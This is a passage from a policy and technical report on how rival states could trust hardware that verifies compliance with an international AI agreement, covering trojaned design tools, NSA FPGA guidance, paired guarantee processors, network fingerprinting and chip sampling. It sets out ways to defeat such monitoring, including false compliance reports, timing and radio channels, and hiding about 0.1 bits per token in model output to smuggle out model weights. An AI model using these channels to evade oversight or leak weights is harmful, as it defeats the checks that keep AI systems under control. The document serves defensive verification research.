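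The gap matters a great deal for a leading AI chip but much less for a small verification chip, which could be designed with inefficient tools and made on an old process. China may therefore be able to design verification chips without American tools well before it can do without those tools in general.

But the US has no more reason to trust Empyrean than China has to trust Synopsys. Empyrean's acquisitions also put logic optimisation, layout and verification tools under one owner, which raises the same problem as buying them all from Synopsys.

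American vendors may also start to sell different products in China. On 30 September 2026 Synopsys announced a partnership with OpenAI to build GPT-Synopsys, an AI model for chip design. IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that Synopsys is exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to offer similar tools there. A separate Chinese edition makes commercial sense, but it would remove a useful safeguard against sabotage. A Chinese buyer can detect an altered copy by comparing it with one bought elsewhere only if the two are supposed to be identical.

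### Denying a tool, reading a design, altering a tool

A government with influence over a vendor might get it to withhold its tool, hand over customers' designs, or ship an altered version of the tool. The legal basis for each is very different, and each threatens a verification chip in a different way.

**Withholding the tool.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country of anything under US jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites the act as its authority to change the rules without prior notice or public comment. The events of 2025 showed that the government has the power to withhold tools. Withholding a tool cannot plant a trojan, and the victim knows at once that it has lost access. The harm comes later, if a state needs to fix a bug in the chip or wants to reproduce the netlist with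 the original tool and can no longer get a licence to run it.

**Obtaining design data.** US rules already bring some information about chips to the government, mainly through factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. One way for a factory to overcome this presumption is to work with designers that meet the Bureau's conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* says these designers must give the factory information, which the factory reports to the government. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved a deadline in this scheme from 13 April to 31 December.

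Reporting of this kind discloses far less than handing over a chip's RTL would, and it doesn't involve the tool vendors. How much a vendor could be forced to disclose depends on what data it holds. Conventional tools run on the customer's computers, so the vendor normally sees a design only when the customer sends part of it in for help with a problem. AI agents that run in the cloud may receive far more. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators with a warrant demand data from cloud providers under US jurisdiction, even if the data is stored abroad. Whether it covers a particular design service would depend on how the service works.

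Losing secrecy matters less for a verification chip with published source code than for a commercial AI chip. The layout could still help an attacker, because it shows exactly where the signing key is and which gates to alter.

In Basu and colleagues' study, the government attacker can compel a vendor to make a hidden change. There is no public record of any government doing this to a design-tool vendor, and the law is much less clear than for export controls. The power to block a sale does not give a government the right to order a sabotaged copy, although a vendor that needs export licences has a strong incentive to cooperate.

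China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and assist the state's intelligence work. The wording is broad enough to cover a request to alter a product, though it does not mention one. The closest well-known US case is from 2016, when a court ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the protection on a single iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the demand after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. That order was also public, whereas an order to corrupt a design tool would have to stay secret to be useful.

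A government may not need a legal order to compromise a vendor's product. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG in 1970 and for decades sold other governments cipher machines that the two agencies could break. Governments can also recruit an employee or ask the company to cooperate. So a state that relies on a rival's vendor can't take much comfort from the lack of a law that permits sabotage.

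### How the NSA guards against an altered design suite

The NSA's guides to FPGAs for US military programmes describe a threat called "Adversary substitutes modified FPGA software design suite". An attacker obtains the vendor's software, alters it, and gets the altered version into the programme's computers by using an insider at the vendor, intercepting the delivery, or breaking into the network. The altered suite adds a trojan or a back door, or weakens the FPGA's security settings.

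The NSA's guides distinguish between substituting the software suite and altering the software while the vendor is developing it. The guide for level 1, the lowest level of assurance, covers only the first of these threats. The guides for levels 2 and 3 cover both.

| Threat | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone substitutes an altered suite | Compare the software's hash with the one the vendor signed. If the vendor supplies none, compare two separately purchased copies or check the output | Compare the hash and also check the output |
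| Someone alters the suite during development at the vendor | Work on an isolated network, and check that the final configuration file is equivalent to the RTL | The same |

At both levels, programmes must also buy from authorised vendors, turn off automatic updates, employ people with at least a Secret clearance and install the software in a protected environment. The NSA's level 3 guide adds that they should use only publicly released software, not special or custom versions. This rule makes it harder to target one customer, and a Chinese edition of an American tool would break it.

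Level 3 allows the output to be checked either by equivalence checking from the RTL to the configuration file or by a reproducible build. In a reproducible build, a third party independently obtains the same version of the software, has a different administrator install it, and runs the same source through it with the same settings. The two configuration files should be identical except for details such as dates in the header. According to the guide, FPGA vendors have already worked on reproducible builds and can provide instructions, so closed tools can apparently give repeatable results too.

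A reproducible build does not help against an alteration made inside the vendor, because both copies of the software contain it. The NSA also writes that hashes and signatures have "no mitigating value" in this case. It considers certifying the whole suite as free of trojans too expensive for any single programme. That leaves equivalence checking, which the guides recommend doing after each step of the design flow because synthesis and layout change so much at once. The check should also cover settings outside the circuit, such as those that control the test port and the storage of keys, because a trojan could leave the test port open without changing any gates.

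#### An infiltrated vendor, but not a hostile one

The NSA assumes that the vendor, as a company, wants its software to be clean, but does not assume that it is. Under the guides, programmes should contact the vendor and the government's own hardware assurance laboratories for help if two builds differ. They should report an unexpected version of the software to the vendor for correction.

That advice is reasonable for the Pentagon, which is a large customer and shares a government with most of its suppliers. It would be poor advice for a Chinese inspector who suspected that Synopsys had altered a tool on the US government's orders, because the inspector would be alerting Synopsys and then relying on its explanation. An American inspector with doubts about Empyrean would have the same problem.

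Other parts of the guidance depend on national institutions in the same way. A security clearance is evidence of loyalty to one state only, and so is the list of authorised vendors. The NSA says that no practical amount of evaluation can rule out a malicious function that someone added to an FPGA family while the manufacturer was designing it. For this risk, it refers programmes to the government's laboratories, which share some of their findings only in classified form. A rival state would have to do the laboratories' work itself, and would start with less help from the manufacturer.

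The NSA's August 2026 guidance for custom chips starts with supplier accreditation. Rambus explains that military programmes must use suppliers accredited by the Defense Department unless they request a waiver, and should add further checks if any work happens outside accredited suppliers. Possible points of attack include design tools, scripts, netlists and the factory's process information. PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development* reports that the accompanying threat catalogue treats licensed cores as untrusted until someone has verified them independently. Rambus and PQShield both sell circuit blocks, and stricter rules could send customers to established sellers like them, but their accounts are consistent with the approach in the FPGA guides.

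Two rival states could adopt the equivalence check more easily than anything else in this guidance, because it doesn't rely on the vendor's signature or on either side's security clearances. But checking an FPGA requires reading its configuration file. The NSA offers to direct programmes to commercial tools that can read these files for several device families. If those tools come from American companies, the US could withhold them from China as it withheld the design tools in 2025, and Chinese inspectors would have to choose an FPGA whose format outsiders have already documented.

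## How two rival states could assure one chip

An agreement between rivals would probably bind both, so each state would inspect the other's data centres. Suppose both install the same verification chip, and the vendor of a design tool used to make it secretly works for State A. The table shows who would gain from each kind of trojan.

| What the trojan does | In State A's data centres | In State B's data centres |
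|---|---|---|
| Reports compliance during a violation | A gains | B would gain, if it could trigger the trojan |
| Leaks models, data or code | B would gain, if it could trigger the trojan | A gains |
| Shuts down the computers | B would gain, if it could trigger the trojan | A gains |

State A can use all three, while State B gets nothing unless it discovers the trojan and learns to control it. State A could also make the chips in State B's data centres falsely report a violation, then use the report as an excuse to leave the agreement.

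The false report of compliance is the easiest to trigger, because State A runs the chips in its own data centres and can feed them any input it likes. To trigger a leak, it has to get a signal into State B's data centre and get the data out. Baker and colleagues point out that the inspected state can hinder both by keeping monitoring devices off the internet, which also makes it hard to signal many devices at once. A shutdown on a date fixed in advance, however, needs no signal. State B can therefore partly protect itself against a corrupt chip in its own data centre, but it has no such control over the chips in State A's.

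### Three ways to agree on a processor

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a small "guarantee processor" that sits with an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and reports on the AI chip's work or restricts it. They describe three ways for rivals to arrive at a processor they both trust:

- **Adopt an existing design.** This is probably the quickest option. But companies develop commercial security features for lower stakes, hurry them to market and often build them into other proprietary parts. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid some of these problems.
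- **Design a new one together.** Engineers from both sides would have to justify every choice, so a choice that made sense only as a back door would stand out.
- **Pair two processors.** Each bloc designs and makes its own chip to the same specification, and the device accepts an output only if both chips produce it.

Aarne and Petrie note that people have suspected the US National Security Agency (NSA) of weakening two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The DES case shows why the reasons for a design matter. Its substitution tables looked suspicious for years because nobody had explained them, but they turned out to protect against an attack not yet publicly known. A state reviewing a rival's finished design would face many unexplained choices like these.

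The first two arrangements mainly protect the source, so the states would still need to check the gates and the layout for anything a corrupt tool added. A pair of processors might catch such a trojan while the device runs.

### What a pair can and cannot stop

Aarne and Petrie leave the technical details of the paired processors for later work. In the simplest version, both processors would receive the same inputs, and a small circuit called the comparator would pass on an output only when their outputs match.

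| What is corrupt | False report | Leak through the output | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | Blocked | Mostly blocked | Possible |
| Both processors, through a shared tool | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The comparator and one processor | Possible | Possible | Possible |

If only State A's processor is corrupt and it reports compliance during a violation, State B's processor will produce a different report, and the comparator will block both. The comparator will also block a report if State A's processor adds secret data to it, because State B's processor would not produce the same data. State A's processor could still send information by varying how long it takes to answer, so the comparator should release outputs on a fixed schedule. The processor could also send information by radio, which the comparator can't block.

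Either processor could leak a shared signing key, so each should have its own, and the inspecting state should require both signatures. Many signature schemes use a random number, in which a corrupt processor could hide a few bits of secret data. RSA signatures with fixed padding avoid this because each message has only one valid signature, which the other processor can check with the public key.

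**The same tool can corrupt both processors.** It can make them give the same false report after the same secret input. This works even if their gates are completely different, because the comparator checks only their outputs. The tool has to recognise the part of each design that writes the report, which is harder if two teams wrote the RTL separately and easier if both started from OpenTitan. Adding a second processor cannot reduce the risk below the chance that the tool is corrupt, and the same limit applies to any group of suppliers that share a tool.

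The obvious remedy is for each bloc to use its own tools, cell library and factory. That looks realistic for a small processor made on an old process, but it does not help if the shared specification contains a mistake, since both processors would reproduce it.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, the device locks down when the two processors' outputs differ, so State A's processor could stop State B's AI chips by giving a wrong answer. The states could agree that a mismatch stops only the reports, and that the AI chips keep running until inspectors arrive. But then a state that wanted a few unmonitored days could cause a mismatch and blame a faulty part. The agreement would therefore need a deadline after which the AI chips must be off unless the pair has been replaced.

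Engineers can usually find out which processor was at fault by replaying the recorded inputs through simulations of both designs and seeing which chip departed from its own source. A state that used its processor to shut down a rival's data centre would probably be caught, but that risk might only lead it to save the attack for a serious crisis, which would do little to reassure the rival.

### The box around the pair

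The comparator needs protection from whoever controls the building, who could otherwise rewire the device to ignore one processor. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the pair would still need a secure enclosure that both sides trust. One solution is to nest several enclosures, each made by a different bloc, so that an intruder would have to defeat them all.

Another option is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other bloc's AI chips. State A wants the enclosures in State B's data centres to be hard to open, so it has a strong incentive to make them well. Aarne and Petrie reject the same exchange for the guarantee processor. The AI chip might need regular permission from this processor, called an operating licence, to keep running, and State A could plant a flaw in this mechanism to restrict State B's chips. The same worry seems to apply to an enclosure that disables the chip when it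 detects tampering, because State A could hide an off switch in the enclosure's sensors or electronics.

Physical protection is also harder to verify than logic. Nobody can prove that an enclosure will resist every drill and probe, so Aarne and Petrie think the two sides may have to develop it together even if they adopt an existing processor design. They expect the extra cost of duplication to be tolerable, for example if security rose from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding.

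### Doing without a shared processor

Baker and colleagues are wary of relying on the AI chips themselves. They estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips because of a security flaw would cost about $120 billion. They consider the problem hardest when the hardware comes from an untrusted supplier and the inspected state operates it. An inspecting state that owns and runs the hardware can buy it from suppliers it trusts and repeat a calculation on devices from several of them.

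Later researchers are no more optimistic about making one chip trustworthy. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They recommend layering several defences, giving the most critical chips the most assurance, and having neutral bodies do the verification. Those bodies would also need design and checking tools, and most of the good tools come from three companies exposed to US pressure.

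*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that avoids the problem because the two states never have to trust the same processor. The device sits where a data centre's network meets the outside world and records a hash of the content of all traffic. Inspectors can later pick some of the hashes and require the inspected state to produce the matching data. A secure facility checks the data without showing it to the inspectors.

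The inspecting state could supply the processor that computes the hashes. The inspected state would worry that this processor might smuggle out secrets along with them. The design therefore works as follows:

1. The hashes leave on an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which is a piece of glass with no electronics, gives the inspected state a copy of the light. It recomputes the hashes and confirms that the fibre carries nothing else.
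2. The hashes then pass through a device controlled by the inspected state, which sends them on at fixed times, so that their timing can't carry a message.
3. The inspecting state has its own splitter after that device and checks that nobody has altered the hashes.

Some fields in network traffic need random values, and either state could hide a message in them if it chose the values alone. Each state therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Both states can check through their splitters that the device used the combined value.

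A corrupt design tool does much less damage here, because each state checks the other's processor with equipment it can design using its own tools. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post about this approach, argues that making chips that both sides trust is probably unworkable, but that each side feels safe enough trusting its domestic chips.

Much of the security in this design depends on the building rather than the chips. Inspectors must ensure that no other cable, radio link or power-line signal leaves the data centre. The permitted traffic can also carry hidden data, since two runs of an untampered AI model may produce slightly different words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one) could get past a check that repeats the calculation. For 200,000 AI chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough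 to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, and making the models' calculations exactly repeatable could bring the figure close to zero. Nobody has yet built and tested the complete device.

### Each state with its own checker

States that want a common chip might not need a common tool to check it, because each can run its own equivalence checker on the same files. If the designers disclose the RTL, the netlist and the layout, State B doesn't have to rely on State A's checker or trust the maker of the synthesis tool.

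This argument seems right as far as it goes, and it favours the state with the weaker industry, because a checker only has to be correct, while a competitive synthesis tool also has to produce fast, small chips. The checker can even take a week to check a small chip. A state could write one itself or adapt an open-source one, and keep its choice secret so that an attacker would not know which bugs to exploit. It could also ask for proof certificates and check those with a still simpler program.

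Neither state could easily block the chip with a made-up complaint about the gates, because it would have to produce an input for which the two circuits give different outputs. Complaints about the source are harder to settle. If State B's engineers say a strange constant looks like a back door, there may be no test that proves them wrong.

Separate checkers also miss what equivalence checking usually misses, such as false cell descriptions, leaks through power consumption and changes made at the factory. Each state therefore has to inspect the cells and some finished chips for itself. Both checkers would also miss a trojan in the agreed source. Both states can read that source, but the one with better engineers is more likely to succeed at hiding a trojan or finding one.

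Baker and colleagues mention rerunning the design tools as another way to check a layout. Even if the tools give repeatable results, rerunning them on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. A small verification chip would need far fewer, but both states would need access to the same tools, and one government may be able to block that access.

### What the states would need to see

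| Item | Why the states need it | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| RTL, including licensed cores | To look for trojans in the source | The chip's designer and the sellers of cores |
| Netlist and test circuitry | To compare the gates with the source | The designer |
| Full layout, including cells and memory blocks | To compare the layout with the netlist, and the chip with the layout | The factory and the owners of the cell library |
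| The factory's final changes to the masks | To explain innocent differences in the finished chip | The factory |
| Firmware, including the permanent start-up code | To check what the processor runs | The designer |
| Records of how keys are made and replaced | To make sure that the designer cannot sign false reports or firmware | The designer and the factory |
| Finished chips to take apart | To check what the factory made | The owner or the factory |

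A government could also forbid a company to disclose any of these. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm companies less than it appears, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips. That argument is unlikely to persuade a company that still has secrets. Far fewer companies would have a reason to refuse if the chip were small, designed for the agreement from the start, and contained no purchased cores.

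The start-up code is easy to overlook. A chip commonly proves which firmware it is running by having the firmware measure itself. Malicious firmware can therefore report the measurements of a clean copy, a danger that Baker and colleagues compare to Thompson's compiler. Inspectors may have to open some chips and read the start-up code directly from the memory cells.

### Inspecting one chip in a thousand

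Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Aarne and Petrie propose detailed tests on perhaps one finished device in every thousand, with the most expensive imaging on only some of those. If inspectors choose each chip with probability p, and n chips have been altered, the chance of choosing at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. (Aarne and Petrie give the right figure, but their footnote labels the formula as the probability that the sample contains none.)

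| Altered chips | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

These odds depend on the attack. A state that wanted to hide a large training run would have to alter many chips, so sampling would probably expose the tampering. But Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and a sample of this size would almost certainly miss it.

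The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half of them, the 63% falls to 39%. Such inspection is also not routine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an auditing framework that includes destructive testing of hardware samples only at its highest level. The framework's creators call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

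Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could work quickly. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and a laboratory that strips and scans them one after another may take a long time. With 100 copies of the chip, the laboratory could expose a different layer in each and scan them all at once. It could also scan only the part of the chip that holds the security functions.

Sampling can't detect a trojan that is already in the reference layout. If a corrupt place-and-route tool puts one there, the factory copies it onto every chip, and every chip matches the reference. The formula counts chips that differ from the layout, and here n is zero, so even inspecting every chip wouldn't help. Many other tests have the same weakness. *COVERT* (2026), a paper about ready-made processors, explains that most trojan-detection methods don't suit such chips, partly because the buyer has no known clean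 version, or "golden model", to compare them with.

Inspectors can catch a trojan in the layout by recovering the circuit from images of a chip and comparing it with the RTL, rather than stopping at the layout. Every chip made from that layout contains the trojan, so one thorough examination is enough. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop a program that checks a scanned layout against its source. The states would therefore need a complete analysis of one or two chips to test the design, and a quicker comparison of many chips to test the production line.

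Aarne and Petrie propose further obstacles for an attacker in the factory. The production machines would not make any other design without permission from an international body. Finished processors would go to randomly chosen testing centres, and customers would receive random devices, so that nobody could direct an altered batch to a particular data centre. These measures protect the agreed design from later changes, so any trojan already in the design would remain.

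### Equipment for nuclear inspections

Arms control negotiators have worked on a similar problem since around 1990. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but measuring its radiation could reveal how the warhead works. Engineers proposed an "information barrier", a device that takes the measurement, keeps the data inside and shows only pass or fail.

The host, who owns the warhead, must be sure that the device doesn't leak secrets, and establishing this is called certification. The inspector must be sure that the device's result is true, and establishing that is called authentication. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains that either is fairly easy alone. But both sides want to be the last to examine the device in private, because whoever has it last could alter it.

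They propose a procedure that gives each side most of what it wants:

1. The two sides design the device together, and neither may include a part that the other does not fully understand.
2. The host examines several identical copies and certifies them all.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection, and at least one more to take home.
4. The inspector's laboratory takes the second copy apart and compares it with the agreed design.
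5. Both sides test the first copy together at the host's site, then use it.

The host has certified whichever copy the inspector picks and can't know in advance which one the inspector will dismantle. Both sides must watch the chosen copy until they use it. States could follow the same steps with verification chips. But random selection catches a few altered copies and misses a trojan that a shared tool has put into all of them, unless the laboratory traces the circuit back to its source.

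Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, divide the device differently. The host supplies the hardware that handles the secret measurements, the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it, and each brings its own unit to display the result. The host then doesn't have to fear hidden circuits in the inspector's hardware, but the inspector still can't be sure that the host's processor will run the firmware faithfully.

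States have accepted each other's equipment for simpler tasks. When the US introduced new inspection equipment under the New START treaty, Russian specialists examined it for 30 days, according to Sandia Lab News. The American team built fewer than 24 sets. An AI agreement could involve thousands of devices with much more complicated chips.

#### A processor from the 1970s

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) wrote that nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that would satisfy both sides, despite nearly 30 years of research. They blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. Most earlier devices were supposed to be simple, but one ran Windows XP, and their own previous prototype used a modern chip with a secret bitstream.

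Their new prototype was an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors and runs at 1 MHz. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. Kütt told Princeton Engineering that scientists could "literally check every transistor in the circuit".

Kütt and Glaser also argue from the chip's age. Engineers designed the 6502 before this kind of warhead inspection was invented, so nobody could have planned to use the chip to cheat in one. Any flaw hidden in it would have had to stay unnoticed for over 40 years and still be useful against software written long afterwards. The chip also predates the design tools discussed in this report, since its designers drew the layout by hand.

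The old computer was fast enough. It took two to three minutes to sort 262,144 radiation pulses by energy, group them into 12 ranges and compare the totals with those of a reference object. In 150 measurements of each, it clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added. The researchers used laboratory sources, not real warheads. The program is about 4,000 bytes long, so both sides could check it byte by byte without trusting a compiler.

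Someone still has to show that the chip in use is the old one. Companies still make the 6502, so the name on the package doesn't prove its age. Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate X-ray microscopy and ways of confirming a part's age or origin. The computer also contains other chips, and the researchers had to add two modern circuit boards to connect the detector. A trojan in one of those could alter the measurements before they reached the processor.

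### Could an old chip do the job for AI?

A 6502 could not monitor a data centre's network. In Kütt and Glaser's prototype it could record at most 20,000 pulses a second. Cankaya and colleagues assume 200-byte packets, and a single 100-gigabit link filled with these carries 62.5 million a second. The 6502 would be about 3,000 times too slow even if it handled each packet as quickly as a pulse, and hashing a packet would take it much longer than recording a pulse.

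An old processor could do some of the slower work. Baker and colleagues suggest checking AI chips' declared work against their power consumption, and an old processor could read the power meter every second. It could also be the comparator for a pair of guarantee processors, if they produced one short report a minute. The comparator is the part that both states have to trust, so it would be a good place for a chip that both can inspect completely.

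The states would probably want a new chip for signing and hashing reports, with a simple design and made with old technology. They could no longer argue that nobody foresaw its purpose, so they would need all the checks on its source, gates and layout. Its larger features would at least be easier to photograph than those of a leading AI chip.

Using somewhat older AI chips would provide much less assurance. A data-centre chip from ten years ago may predate any plan for an AI agreement, but intelligence agencies already had good reasons to put general-purpose back doors into computers. Such a chip is also far too complicated for anyone to check every transistor.

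Old or simple chips can't repeat part of a training run to check a declaration. For that, Baker and colleagues propose a separate cluster of AI chips that the inspecting state supplies and operates, in a building where the inspected state controls everything that leaves. The inspecting state can then trust the results, and the inspected state relies on guards, walls and perhaps a metal shield against radio signals to protect its secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly combines special-purpose verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but guarding one building is a more familiar task than proving that an AI chip with billions of transistors contains no trojan.

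If none of these arrangements gives enough assurance, the states can fall back on a check that needs no trusted chip. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners of AI chips to switch them off if inspectors could not otherwise be confident about how the chips were being used. Inspectors could visit in person to confirm that the chips stayed off.
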